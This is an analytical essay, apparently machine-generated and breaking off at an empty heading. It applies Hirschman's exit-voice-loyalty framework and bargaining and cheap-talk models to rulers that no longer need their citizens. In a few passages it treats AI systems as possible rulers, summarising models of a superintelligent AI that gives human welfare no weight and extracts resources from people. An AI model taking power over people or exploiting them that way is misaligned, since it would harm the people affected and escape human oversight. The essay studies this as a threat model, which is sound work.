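# Exit, Voice and Loyalty When Citizens Lose Their Leverage over Rulers

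## What exit, voice and loyalty mean, and what gives them force

In 1970 the economist Albert O. Hirschman proposed a framework for how people react when an organization they depend on starts to serve them badly. They can leave (exit), or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes them slower to leave and readier to speak up. His book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, dealt mostly with firms and their customers, but political scientists have since applied the framework to emigration, protest, voting and taxation. The people complaining usually have something the other side wants, such as their business, their work, their votes or at least their silence, and the framework looks rather different when they don't.

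Hirschman began by observing that every firm, party or state slips from time to time, and he was concerned with slips that can be repaired. When a manufacturer lets quality slide, some customers stop buying, and the drop in revenue alerts the managers that something is wrong. This kind of exit takes no argument or organizing. Voice is messier, and Hirschman defined it as any attempt to change a bad state of affairs instead of escaping from it, whether by petitioning the managers, appealing over their heads or protesting in public. A letter to a railway company and a march on the capital both qualify, with or without a threat behind them.

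Hirschman's thinking started with the Nigerian railways. In the 1960s trucks competed successfully with trains even for peanuts, which had to travel some 800 miles from the north of the country to the ports, a distance that should have favored rail. The railways did not improve in response, although an economist would expect competition to have that effect. They could draw on the public treasury, so the exit of shippers did not much worry their managers. It also removed the shippers who cared most about good service and would have complained the most, because they were the first to switch to trucks.

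Hirschman's second example was public schools. Milton Friedman had recommended vouchers because parents could then express their views by moving their children instead of going through "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman replied that the direct way to express a view is to state it. He also expected the parents who cared most about quality to leave a declining school first. The school, which is funded by taxes rather than fees, then loses the people who would have fought to improve it, and its officials may even welcome having fewer complaints.

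Easy exit can weaken voice by making people less willing to complain. But Hirschman also thought that managers listen more carefully to a complaint from someone who might leave, so he did not conclude that exit should be hard. Loyalty mattered to him because it eases this conflict. A loyal member could leave but puts it off, and complains in the meantime.

Later writers have used "loyalty" differently. In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017), loyalty is something people do. They accept the loss and carry on as before because they are powerless to do otherwise. The political theorist Brian Barry, an early critic of Hirschman, called something close to this silent non-exit. A separate line of research, which began with studies of love affairs, marriages and jobs, adds a fourth response, neglect, and treats loyalty as waiting hopefully for better times.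 Such disagreements help explain why Dowding, John and colleagues, in their review of the field, *Exit, voice and loyalty*, found the results somewhat disappointing compared with the original insight. They attributed this to the schema being more complex than it first appears. Here loyalty has Hirschman's meaning, except in discussions of formal games, where it means staying and accepting the loss.

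In a 1974 article that reused the book's main title, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman decided that he had been too timid in his praise of voice, partly because voice conveys more information than exit. Demand for day care for small children, for example, had grown before either parents or providers knew how to do it well. When a parent withdraws a child, the provider learns at most that something displeased somebody, whereas a parent who complains can explain what was wrong. Hirschman contrasted this rich detail with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". Sometimes suppliers don't even learn from exit that customers are unhappy, because customers circulate among equally bad suppliers and each supplier gains new ones as fast as it loses old ones. The need in such cases, he argued, is to educate the producer. Voice then works through its content rather than through pressure, though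 a day-care provider presumably wants to please the parents, who often pay for the care.

### From firms to governments

The book had dealt only briefly with the state. Hirschman returned to the subject in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), when military regimes were spreading in Latin America and people were fleeing the Eastern bloc. The subject was also personal for him. He had left Berlin in 1933 and, according to Jeremy Adelman's introduction to the essay in *The Essential Hirschman*, later wrote of his guilt at leaving so many other Jews behind.

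The essay begins with societies in which exit is so easy that no state forms. In 1944 the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss described how families among the Nambikuara of central Brazil joined another band if they found their chief too demanding or too poor at finding food. Hirschman was careful not to infer too much from this, because open land can also encourage slavery where lords already have laborers under them. He also doubted that a band always learns from departures. When people leave because they have lost a quarrel, those who remain are probably glad to see them go. A band is more likely to improve when people leave because another band is better managed.

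Governments can benefit when discontented citizens leave. Tens of millions of people emigrated from Europe in the nineteenth century, and their governments mostly did not mind. Emigration relieved the pressure of a growing population without leaving industry short of workers. Many anarchists, socialists and would-be revolutionaries also left. In Italy, in the decade before the First World War, higher emigration was associated with a smaller socialist vote. Hirschman suspected that emigration also had some benefit for those who stayed, because governments may have found it safer to extend the vote to them once some of the discontented had gone. Authoritarian regimes have also used exit to remove opponents, sometimes choosing to deport them rather than treat them more harshly.

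Exit alarms a government when it takes away people the government wants to keep. In the late 1950s Ireland was losing about 15 in every thousand residents each year, the highest rate in a century, and people who had called emigration a safety valve began to say the country was bleeding to death. In 1958 a national plan for economic development, which tried to remove the cause of the departures, went through unopposed. Emigration fell in the 1960s, but Hirschman left open how far the plan was responsible, since Britain's troubled economy was also absorbing fewer newcomers. East Germany faced a similar flood of departures to the West and built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to make leaving impossible. The comparison is loose, but both governments acted because they cared that their people were leaving in dangerous numbers.

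### Labor, taxes and the capacity for revolt

These cases differ from the Nigerian railways in leverage, which is the ability to penalize a ruler, or withhold something it needs, if it does not listen. A "ruler" here is whoever or whatever decides for a population, whether a person, a party, a state or an AI system. Citizens have had many sources of leverage, including elections, but three underlie the rest.

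A ruler that needs people's labor has to keep them reasonably healthy and on its territory, and it loses output when they strike, work less hard or emigrate. This restraint on the ruler disappears if hired foreigners or machines, including AI, can do the work equally well.

A ruler who depends on taxes cannot take so much that people hide their wealth, move it abroad or stop producing it. This restraint disappears if the ruler finds income that doesn't come from the people, such as oil revenue or foreign aid.

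The argument about taxes is old. Montesquieu saw it in the bill of exchange, a written order for payment that let merchants send wealth across borders without leaving a trace. Princes who could no longer seize such wealth had to govern more wisely than they might have intended. Adam Smith made the related point that land can't be moved or hidden, but the owner of capital can take it to another country if a tax collector pries too much. Hirschman admired these passages, but he observed that by the 1970s the rich were moving their money abroad to fight off reforms that would have taxed privilege or spread the gains from growth. Leverage protects the people who have it, and they may not be the people a government treats worst.

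The **capacity for revolt** can restrain a ruler even when the ruler could do without people's work and money. People may still be able to overthrow the ruler, or make it too difficult to govern them against their will. This restraint disappears if the ruler can put down any uprising with a force that needs few people and does not refuse orders.

Unlike the other two, revolt can grow when exits are blocked. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a review written for the fiftieth anniversary of Hirschman's book, uses the example of a dictator who wonders whether it is safe to raise the price of water fivefold. Nobody can stop drinking water, so people who would otherwise have coped separately have a reason to act together. Protest normally takes time and carries risk, and each person would rather leave it to others. But Hirschman noticed that at such moments people come to want to take part for its own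 sake, which economists tend to miss. This happened in the United States after the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University in 1970. Such outbursts are hard to predict, which is perhaps part of why rulers fear them. But rulers would fear them only if the crowd could do them some damage.

### Harm by mistake and harm by choice

In Hirschman's account, organizations decline by accident. Their managers would do better if they noticed the problem and had a reason to address it, and exit and voice can provide either or both. Clark and colleagues, who turned the framework into a formal game, acknowledge that they depart from him on this point. In their account, a government causes the deterioration deliberately, by raising taxes, cutting services or devaluing the currency. A competent finance ministry knows before it devalues that imports will become more expensive for consumers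 and that exporters will find it easier to sell abroad, so complaints about import prices give it no new information.

A ruler can harm people by mistake or by choice. It harms them by mistake when it lacks some fact that would have led it to choose differently, given its own goals. It harms them by choice when it knows what the policy does to them and still prefers that policy to the alternatives. Information can correct a mistake, but preventing harm by choice seems to require leverage, because the only thing left to change is the consequences the ruler faces for the policy.

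Real decisions often combine harm a government chose with harm it caused by mistake. A government may cut a food subsidy knowing that this will hurt the poor, but not knowing that it will starve people in one province. Whether it would change its mind after a report from that province depends on whether deaths there matter to its goals, either in themselves or because they get in the way of something else it wants. The people in the province may be unable to tell whether the government meant to starve them, because hunger feels the same either way.

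Information is not always enough, even when the harm began as an accident. The Nigerian railway managers could see for themselves that the peanuts were going by truck, but the treasury spared them from having to act. Voice in Hirschman's book therefore means both informing and pressing, which he did not always distinguish. Most complaints do some of each, though his day-care example is nearly all information and a strike is nearly all pressure. When a government gives way to a complaint, it is usually hard to know whether it responded to the information or the pressure.

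Voice is information-only when citizens can tell the ruler about a complaint but have no leverage to back it up. They cannot strike, withhold taxes, put pressure on the ruler by emigrating, or join a rebellion that has a chance of success, and the ruler knows this. Their complaint can only change what the ruler believes.

It also helps to assume that the ruler is an optimizer. Human managers sometimes fix a problem out of embarrassment or ignore one out of laziness, and either would complicate the comparison. An optimizing ruler does neither, unless its objective includes avoiding embarrassment or effort. It chooses the policy *p* with the highest expected value of *U*(*p*, *s*), where *U* is its objective and *s* stands for the facts about the country that it does not fully know. The objective may include the citizens' welfare, and the weight it gives to that welfare is the ruler's goodwill,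 which can be large, small or zero. A credible threat to strike lowers the expected value of every policy that would provoke the strike. Information-only voice does not change *U* and can change only the ruler's estimate of *s*. Even a true complaint therefore has no effect on policy if the same policy still has the highest expected value under the new estimate.

If such a ruler no longer needs its people's labor, taxes or obedience, and they cannot overthrow it, can complaints that carry only information still make it correct its mistakes? And if they sometimes can, does the ruler have to wish its people well, or could it have its own reasons to listen?

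## Bargaining models: why voice without a threat should fail

In the best-known formal versions of Hirschman's framework, complaints have force only because the people complaining could hurt the ruler by leaving. Clark and colleagues show this with a two-player game that has five possible endings. The game begins after a government has taken a benefit from a citizen, perhaps by raising her taxes or denying her a civil right. The benefit is worth 1 to both sides, so every other number in the game is a multiple of its value.

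The citizen moves first, and she can leave, complain or stay silent. Leaving gives her an exit payoff, *E*, which is higher for a skilled worker who can easily change careers than for an unskilled one. Besides emigration, exit here includes voting against the government, moving savings and working less, so a strike would presumably count too. If she stays silent, she gets 0, and the government keeps the benefit and also gets *L*, the value to it of her staying and carrying on as before. Clark and colleagues mention political support and investment, and one could add the labor, taxes and military service that states have historically needed from their citizens, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the risks of gradual AI development.

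Complaining lowers her payoff by *c*, which might represent an afternoon of letter writing or a prison sentence. The government then either returns the benefit or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides whether to leave or stay. The table shows both sides' payoffs, first in symbols and then for three sets of values with *c* = 0.1. Each cell lists the citizen's payoff first.

| Ending | In symbols | *L* = 3, *E* = 0.4 | *L* = 0.2, *E* = 0.4 | *L* = 3, *E* = −0.5 |
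|---|---|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | *E*, 1 | 0.4, 1 | 0.4, 1 | −0.5, 1 |
| She stays silent | 0, 1 + *L* | 0, 4 | 0, 1.2 | 0, 4 |
| She complains and the government gives way | 1 − *c*, *L* | 0.9, 3 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.9, 3 |
| She complains, the government ignores her, she leaves | *E* − *c*, 1 | 0.3, 1 | 0.3, 1 | −0.6, 1 |
| She complains, the government ignores her, she stays | −*c*, 1 + *L* | −0.1, 4 | −0.1, 1.2 | −0.1, 4 |

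Because each player can foresee what the other will do, we can solve such a game by backward induction, starting from the last decision and working back. With *L* = 3 and *E* = 0.4, the citizen will leave if the government ignores her complaint, since leaving gives her 0.3 and staying gives her −0.1. The government would then have only the benefit it took, worth 1, whereas giving way keeps a citizen worth 3, so it gives way. She foresees this and complains, because complaining gives her 0.9 and leaving at once would give her only 0.4.

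Now let *L* fall to 0.2. She would still leave if the government ignored her complaint, but the government would rather keep the 1 it took than keep a citizen worth 0.2. Since complaining would achieve nothing, she leaves without doing so and gets 0.4, instead of the 0.3 she would have after the cost of complaining.

With *L* = 3 and *E* = −0.5, the government needs her as much as it did in the first case, but exit would leave her worse off than staying. If it ignores her, she will stay, because −0.1 is better than −0.6. The government therefore gets 4 by ignoring her and only 3 by giving way, so she keeps quiet and accepts the loss. Her loyalty is worth a great deal to the government, but she gets nothing for it because she would stay anyway.

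So the government gives way only if *E* is above 0, which makes her threat to leave credible, and *L* is above 1. Clark and colleagues call a government **dependent** on a citizen when *L* is above 1, meaning that it values keeping her more than what it took from her. Otherwise it is **autonomous**. A government can depend on one group and be autonomous from another. It can also depend equally on two groups and still treat them differently, because one can leave more easily. Clark and colleagues suggest this is one reason the US government rescued the banks so much faster than the car manufacturers in 2008.

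A very good exit option can also make voice disappear. If *E* were 0.95, the citizen would leave at once even though the government would have given way, because a successful complaint would bring her only 0.9. Clark and colleagues see this in rich parents who could force a public school to improve but pay for a private one instead.

### When the ruler stops needing people

Suppose *E* stays at 0.4 while *L* falls gradually from 3 to 0. The citizen keeps her influence over this dispute until *L* reaches 1, then loses all of it. But 1 stands for the value of whatever the government took, which varies from dispute to dispute. A government that values her staying at $200 would return a $150 fee to keep her, but not a plot of land worth $5,000. As its need for her shrinks, she can win only smaller and smaller disputes, and when *L* is 0 she can't win any.

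At that point exit still gives her *E*, so it can protect her, but it puts no pressure on the government. Voice is worth −*c* because it gains her nothing. Loyalty leaves her with whatever the government has not taken yet. The game ends after the government takes one benefit, though a government in this position seems to have little reason to stop there.

Even a citizen's ability to find refuge elsewhere may depend on somebody needing her. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers AI systems that give human welfare no weight and are too strong for any government to punish. If several of them compete for what people produce, each has a reason to take less than it could, because people can move to a rival. If none of them wanted human output, none would have a reason to attract people, though people might still find an AI that left them alone.

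Thompson then removes the rivals. People have no moves in the model, so they can neither punish the AI nor leave it. He is still fairly hopeful, because an AI that takes everything today destroys people's reason to produce tomorrow. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that taking everything yields 10 now and 1 in every later period, while a moderate tax yields 4 in every period. The AI then prefers the tax if it values a gain in the next period at least two-thirds as much as the same gain today. Thompson expects an AI that can live indefinitely to be at least that patient.

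Patience helps only if the AI wants what people will make in the future. If machines can make it more cheaply, the later 4s shrink toward 0, and taking 10 now is better however patient the AI is. Thompson answers with comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better than people at everything may prefer to leave the dull work to them, because its own computing power has better uses. Human work then has some value to the AI, but that may not cover the food, land and energy people need. In his bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take from people, and they produce just enough to live on unless it pays them in advance. Holding back work this way is close to a strike, and it also works only if the AI wants the goods.

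### Why powerful citizens are quiet

In the basic game, a dependent government takes a benefit from a citizen who can leave, then returns it when she complains. This is odd, because the government could simply have left the benefit alone. Clark and colleagues therefore add an opening move in which the government decides whether to take the benefit. They also lower the government's payoff slightly whenever she complains, and assume that *E* is below 1, since otherwise she would leave even if the government took nothing.

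If the government takes nothing, it gets *L* and the citizen keeps her benefit, worth 1. With *L* = 3 and *E* = 0.4, the government takes nothing, because if it took the benefit, she would complain, it would back down, and it would end up with slightly less than 3. With *L* = 0.2, it takes the benefit and she leaves, because the benefit is worth more to it than the 0.2 it would get by taking nothing. With *L* = 3 and *E* = −0.5, it also takes the benefit, since she will stay regardless and it ends up with 4.

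Nobody complains in any of these cases, because the powerful citizen doesn't need to and the weak one would waste her effort. Clark and colleagues' example of powerful citizens who stay silent is the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family that reportedly controlled 40 percent of the country's stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto means "To be, not to be seen".

This makes it hard to measure who has influence. A researcher who counts complaints and concessions will miss people the government was careful not to annoy. Silence is ambiguous too, because a government that hears no complaints may be autonomous or may depend heavily on people who can't leave. Clark and colleagues think observers misread East Germany this way before 1989.

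### Complaints that governments ignore

Governments often ignore complaints, which should not happen if citizens complain only when they know it will work. Clark and colleagues explain this with a model in which the citizen does not know whether the government depends on her. Suppose she gets *E* = 0.4 if she leaves at once, and complaining lowers her payoff by *c* = 0.1. If she complains and the government is dependent, she gets 0.9. If it is autonomous, she leaves and gets 0.3. She should therefore complain if she thinks there is at least a one-in-six chance that the government is dependent, so complaining can be rational even when she expects it to fail five times out of six. If complaining were more dangerous, with *c* = 0.5, the chance would have to be at least five in six.

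The government may also not know whether a citizen would really leave. Citizens who have nowhere to go can then complain alongside those who do and hope that the government can't tell them apart. With *L* = 3, the government gets 3 if it gives way. If it ignores the citizen, it gets 1 if she would leave and 4 if she would not, so it should give way if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that she would leave. Clark and colleagues conclude that uncertainty can help otherwise powerless citizens, who should be careful not to reveal how few options they have.

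But bluffing gets harder as the government needs citizens less. The government gives way only if it believes the chance that a citizen will leave is at least 1/*L*, which is one in three when *L* is 3 and four in five when *L* is 1.25. Once *L* falls below 1, the government would ignore even a citizen who was certain to leave, so what it believes about her no longer matters.

In both versions the uncertainty is about the threat. In one, the citizen doesn't know whether her leaving would hurt the government; in the other, the government doesn't know whether she would leave. Both know what the policy does, so the government still can't learn from a complaint that it has made a mistake.

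### Organizing, bargaining and two kinds of loyalty

An earlier model, Gehlbach's (2006) *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, stays closer to Hirschman's idea of loyalty and treats voice mainly as organizing to bargain. A leadership and its citizens divide something worth 1. If the citizens leave, they get *a* and the leadership gets *b*. Because *a* + *b* is less than 1, both sides always prefer some division to the citizens leaving.

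Citizens who have not organized get an offer of *a*, just enough to keep them. If they give up *w* to organize, the two sides split the gain from staying together equally, and the citizens receive (1 + *a* − *b*)/2. Gehlbach assumes an even split for simplicity, but any split that gave the citizens some of the gain would lead to similar conclusions. They organize if *w* is less than the improvement over *a*, which is (1 − *a* − *b*)/2.

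With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, organizing raises the citizens' share from 0.2 to 0.55, a gain of up to 0.35. If *b* rises to 0.7, because the leadership can manage nearly as well without them, organizing raises the citizens' share only to 0.25, a gain of 0.05. At *b* = 0.8 the leadership loses nothing if the citizens leave, so the citizens gain nothing by organizing. Gehlbach sees something similar in Russia in the 1990s, where many workers quietly put up with months of unpaid wages. Unpaid wages were concentrated in firms that dominated their local labor market and had little to fear from workers leaving, so the workers could expect to gain little from a strike.

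People with poor exits do much better in Gehlbach's model than in the game of Clark and colleagues. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.1, citizens who have not organized get nothing, but organizing gives them 0.45. They gain more from organizing than people who could leave comfortably, which fits Hirschman's worry that easy exit undermines voice. They do well because a breakdown in the talks would hurt the leadership, and Gehlbach's bargaining rule lets organized citizens use this. In the game of Clark and colleagues, a citizen can't credibly threaten to leave if leaving would make her worse off. In both models, though, voice works only if the ruler would lose something when the relationship ends.

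Gehlbach distinguishes between two kinds of loyalty. The first is an "exit tax", which makes leaving more painful and so lowers *a*. Suppose organizing costs 0.3 and *b* is 0.1. Citizens with *a* = 0.4 don't organize and receive 0.4. If attachment to their country lowers *a* to 0.2, they organize and win 0.55, but keep only 0.25 after the cost of organizing. This kind of loyalty leads them to speak up but leaves them worse off. The second is a "voice subsidy", which makes organizing less of a burden. If it cuts the cost from 0.3 to 0.1, citizens with *a* = 0.4 organize too. They win 0.65 and keep 0.55, more than the 0.4 they received before. Neither kind helps citizens against a ruler who loses nothing when they leave.

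Leaders in this model always want to make organizing harder. They may or may not want to block exit, since people who can't leave are easier to satisfy but more likely to organize. A real ruler may not always want silence. Gehlbach's leaders already know everything relevant about the policy, so they can only lose when citizens organize. His conclusion lists members' private information among the things the model leaves out. He adds that a model that included it would still need some conflict of interest, because otherwise leaders could ask how they were doing, as the New York mayor Ed Koch liked to do, and believe the reply.

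### Having no way out

This omission is central to the political scientist Leonard Schoppa's criticism of both models in *Taking Voice Seriously*. He argues that they assume full information and a fixed amount to divide, so a complaint can only show that a group is able to threaten the government. Real governments often don't know how a new policy will affect people, and the people affected usually find out first.

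"Fixed pie" doesn't quite describe Gehlbach's model, since he points out that both sides gain by avoiding a departure. But the dispute is over a fixed amount, so whatever the citizen loses the government gains. Neither model allows for a policy that is worse for the government than the government thinks.

Schoppa also thinks the models leave out the hardest part of politics, getting people to act together. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only situations where people have solved this problem or never had it. Joining a protest is risky if few others come and fairly safe if many do, so each person's decision depends on how many others they expect to come. A shock, such as a fivefold rise in the price of water, can change these expectations all at once. Strong ties between neighbors, which form where people rarely move away, also help people act together.

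He concludes that governments should respond best when leaving is either very easy or impossible. When it is very easy, they respond for the reasons Clark and colleagues give. When it is impossible, people organize and complain until the government responds. In between, many people find leaving too hard and organizing not quite worth the effort, so they do neither. More choice could then make a government less responsive, for example if a school voucher program gave parents just enough of an alternative to stop them from going to meetings.

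A government can also listen to a group that is unable to overthrow it. A ruler can raise the price of water in steps and stop at the first signs of organizing. Rulers who depend on taxes also have a reason to find out when peasants are about to eat their seed corn, and Schoppa cites research by Ahmed and Stasavage that links early councils to this need for information.

Some recent evidence is closer to Schoppa's view than to the games. Smith and Hill (2026), in *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit*, studied 316 communities on the discussion site Reddit, all run by unelected volunteer moderators. They measured voice by the number of negative posts about moderators per day, and exit by the share of active users who stopped posting. About once a month, they checked whether the rules or the moderators had changed. In an otherwise typical community, the estimated chance of a change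 was 22 percent when voice was fairly low (the first quartile) and 38 percent when it was fairly high (the third). For exit, the corresponding figures were 32 and 33 percent. Voice did not seem to matter more when more people were leaving. Smith and Hill suggest that complaints tell moderators what is wrong, while people leave for many reasons.

These are correlations, and some of them may run backward, since an unpopular new rule would produce both a change and many complaints. The data also don't separate rules that answered the critics from rules that cracked down on them. The weak result for exit damages Clark and colleagues' argument less than it seems to, because in their game a threat can work without anyone carrying it out, so actual departures are a poor measure of it. The study gives some support to the idea that complaints provide information. But Reddit users can leave easily,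 and moderators presumably want them to stay, so it can't show that complaints would work on a ruler with nothing to lose.

### If nobody can revolt

Schoppa's trapped citizens have some leverage left, because they might rebel. The game of Clark and colleagues can easily include this threat. Its basic version leaves out the harm a protest does to the government, on the grounds that the government suffers it whether or not it gives way. That is reasonable for a march that ends by evening, but a revolt may continue until the government yields. If continued revolt would lower the government's payoff by more than 1, the government returns the benefit even to a citizen who could never leave. If it can put down any revolt without loss, it ignores her, as it did when *L* = 3 and *E* = −0.5.

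The warning signs then lose their value too. When people begin to organize over the price of water, a dictator learns how close they are to revolt, but this information is useless if revolt is impossible. News about the seed corn is equally useless to a ruler that doesn't live on the harvest. People may also be less likely to organize. In Schoppa's account, protest can succeed if enough people take part, so it makes sense to join when you expect others to. If no number of participants is enough, this reason disappears, though some people will still protest for its own sake.

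A report of unintended harm can work without a threat. Clark and colleagues come close to saying this when they compare their game with Hirschman's account of accidental decline. They note that if a government has done damage by accident and would want to repair it, the citizen can simply let it know.

Suppose a ruler needs nothing from a valley's inhabitants and plans to divert their river to cool its machines, expecting a gain of 1. The villagers know that the river turns salty in late summer. The salt would ruin the cooling system, so the ruler would lose 0.3. If it learns this in time, it will leave the river alone, even if it gives the villagers' welfare no weight.

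If the harm falls only on the villagers, what they tell the ruler can change its decision only if it has some goodwill toward them. Suppose it gives their losses a tenth of the weight it gives its own gains. It expects them to lose 1, which it counts as 0.1, so it takes the river. The villagers then report that they have no other drinking water and that their loss is closer to 20. The ruler counts this as 2, which is more than its gain, and gives the river back. A ruler with no goodwill would give their losses no weight and keep the river.

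In both cases the villagers succeed without making a threat, provided the ruler believes them. But villagers who only wanted their river back would have good reason to say the same thing.

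## Information models: when a ruler gains by listening

A ruler that needs nothing from its citizens may still prefer not to hurt them more than it has to. A simple example, not taken from the published models, shows how much goodwill this takes. Suppose a ruler gains 1 from a policy that causes its citizens a total loss of *k*. It counts their loss as a loss of *wk* to itself, where *w* is its goodwill towards them. If it knows *k*, it drops the policy when *wk* is at least 1, whether or not the citizens could strike, leave or revolt.

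A little goodwill is therefore enough when the harm is large and the gain small. With *w* = 0.05, the ruler gives up its gain of 1 to spare the citizens a loss of 40, which it counts as 2, but not to spare them a loss of 15, which it counts as 0.75.

The game of Clark and colleagues is a much harder case because the benefit is worth 1 to both sides. With *k* = 1, the ruler returns it only if *w* is at least 1, meaning that it cares about the citizen at least as much as about itself. Many taxes come close to this, since the treasury gains most of what the taxpayer loses. Information protects people best against waste, where they lose far more than the ruler gains.

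The ruler usually doesn't know *k*. Suppose that nine policies in ten cause the citizens a loss of 1 and the tenth causes a loss of 40, and that the ruler can't tell which is which. The average loss is 4.9, which a ruler with *w* = 0.05 counts as about 0.25, so it adopts them all. If the citizens can point out the worst policy, the ruler drops only that one, and the citizens' average loss per policy falls from 4.9 to 0.9. The ruler's average payoff rises by only 0.1, so it would stop reading complaints if reading them reduced that payoff by more than 0.1.

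A ruler that already knows *k* learns nothing from a complaint. A ruler with *w* = 0 has no use for the information unless it matters for some other aim, as the salt in the river mattered for the cooling system.

### Why free information never hurts the ruler

In *Comparison of Experiments*, the statistician David Blackwell (1951) called one source of information, or "experiment", more informative than another if a decision maker could do at least as well with it in every possible decision problem. He proved that this holds whenever someone with the results of the first experiment could imitate the second by adding noise.

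Suppose a ruler can read either the citizens' original letters or copies in which a clerk has smudged a quarter of the place names. A ruler with the originals could smudge the names too, so the originals are at least as useful as the copies. Receiving no letters is the extreme case, in which everything is smudged. Free information therefore never hurts a single decision maker, who can always ignore it.

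Conversely, if one source is at least as good as another for every decision, the second must be equivalent to the first with noise added. In 1951 Blackwell could prove this only for two possible states of the world. Sherman and Stein proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

But "every decision" includes decisions that harm the people who supplied the information. For example, a household has either 2 or 10 sacks of grain, with equal probability, and sending a collector costs the ruler the equivalent of 7 sacks. The ruler expects to find 6 sacks, so it leaves the household alone. The household then asks for help with a leaking roof because rain is getting into its 10 sacks. The ruler sends the collector and gains 3 sacks net, while the household loses all its grain. Blackwell's result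 still holds, because it ranks information by how useful it is to the decision maker, whatever the decision maker wants.

The household will be more careful next time. Sato and Shimizu (2025) describe Blackwell's comparison as one for an individual making choices under uncertainty. Such an individual can treat evidence like a thermometer reading, but people choose what to tell a ruler based on how they expect the ruler to respond.

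### Believing people who want something

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of this problem. An informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call such messages cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending them, they bind nobody, and nobody can check them. Here the receiver is a ruler and the senders are citizens.

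Suppose a ruler controls a dam above farmland, and only the farmers know how dry their fields are. Let *t* be the gate opening, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open), that the ruler would choose if it knew this too. Every value of *t* is equally likely. If the ruler sets the gate at *a*, it loses (*a* − *t*)², so large errors hurt much more than small ones. The farmers lose (*a* − *t* − *b*)², so they want the gate open wider than the ruler does by an amount *b*, known as their bias. They don't want unlimited water, which would flood the fields. The ruler knows *b* but not *t*, and the farmers can't punish it for any decision.

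The ruler can't rely on the farmers to be exactly honest, because they would add *b* to every report if the ruler took them at their word. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model gives the example of an adviser who favors military intervention but, instead of telling the president this, says that the conflict is very serious.

Farmers can still report honestly if their reports are vague. Suppose they say only whether their fields are "moist" or "dry", with a cut-off at *c*. A ruler who hears "moist" knows that *t* lies between 0 and *c*, and sets the gate at the midpoint, *c*/2. A ruler who hears "dry" sets it at (1 + *c*)/2. Farmers whose fields are exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two words, since otherwise some farmers near it would lie. Their preferred opening, *c* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two settings, which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

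If *b* is 1/20, the cut-off with two words is 0.4, and a third word is possible. By the same reasoning, each range must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, which is 0.2 here. Three ranges covering the interval from 0 to 1 therefore have lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53.

| What the farmers report | Opening the ruler would choose if it knew | Opening it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Moist | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
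| Dry | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Parched | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

Farmers for whom *t* is 0.10 would like an opening of 0.15. They truthfully say "moist", which gets them 0.07, because "dry" would get them 0.30, which is further from what they want. A fourth word is impossible because the ranges would need a combined length of at least 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6, or 1.2.

The three reports reduce the ruler's average squared error from about 0.083, when it hears nothing, to 0.016. The farmers' average loss falls by the same amount, so they too would prefer a ruler that can believe them.

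The farmers in greatest need can describe it least precisely. "Parched" covers more than half of the scale, so the ruler can't tell an emergency at 0.95 from a problem at 0.50 and sets the gate at 0.73 for both. This follows from the direction of the bias, because people who always want more must be vague about extreme need to be believed.

As *b* rises, the cut-off between "moist" and "dry" falls, reaching 0 when *b* is 1/4. At that point even farmers whose fields need almost no water would say "dry", so the word carries no information. From *b* = 1/4 upward, the ruler sets the gate at 0.5 whatever they say. Sobel and Crawford proved that all equilibria in a broader class of such games have this form, in which the sender reveals only which range the truth lies in. Under further assumptions, they showed that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. In their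 *Corrigendum*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in one of the proofs but confirmed the theorem.

With closer preferences, people can inform a ruler through what they say, but closer preferences don't guarantee that this happens. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, points out that every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium. If the ruler ignores all messages, the farmers have no reason to make them informative, and if the messages are uninformative, the ruler is right to ignore them. A ruler and a population could be stuck in this equilibrium even though both would gain by leaving it.

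### Ways around the limit

The dam example has only one gate, but real complaints are about many things. Wolitzky describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to buy either one. The buyer would learn nothing from praise for both goods, but the seller can credibly say which one is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, people who would exaggerate every need might be believed when they say that the clinic matters more to them than the road, because talking up one means playing down the other.

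Wolitzky doubts that the seller's honesty is robust. The seller doesn't care which good the buyer takes, so a slightly higher commission on one could decide what the seller says. Citizens, however, care which repair they get, and their interests are close to the ruler's if the ruler has already decided to pay for a repair and wants it to do the most good.

A ruler can also compare reports from several people. In a second example from Wolitzky, two senders know the truth, and the receiver threatens to take an action both would hate if their reports differ. Each sender therefore tells the truth as long as the other does. Wolitzky says it is not necessarily realistic to assume that such an action exists, but a similar argument can work without it when the range of possible truths is wide compared with the senders' biases. The method would fail if the senders could agree on a story beforehand,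 as neighbors usually can.

None of this helps if the ruler and the citizens want exactly opposite things. Wolitzky notes that every equilibrium is then equivalent to babbling. The ruler would use anything it learned from cheap talk against the people speaking, so they have no reason to tell it anything.

The difficulty changes if people can prove what they say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates cheap talk from an approach that began with Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose each village can send a soil sample that the ruler can test. The driest village sends one, so the ruler knows that any village that sent nothing is less dry. The second driest then does better by sending one too. The same reasoning applies to each next-driest village, until silence suggests that a village has plenty of water. This works only if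 the ruler knows that every village could have sent a sample. There is also no equally good test for grief or humiliation.

### Complaints that cost something

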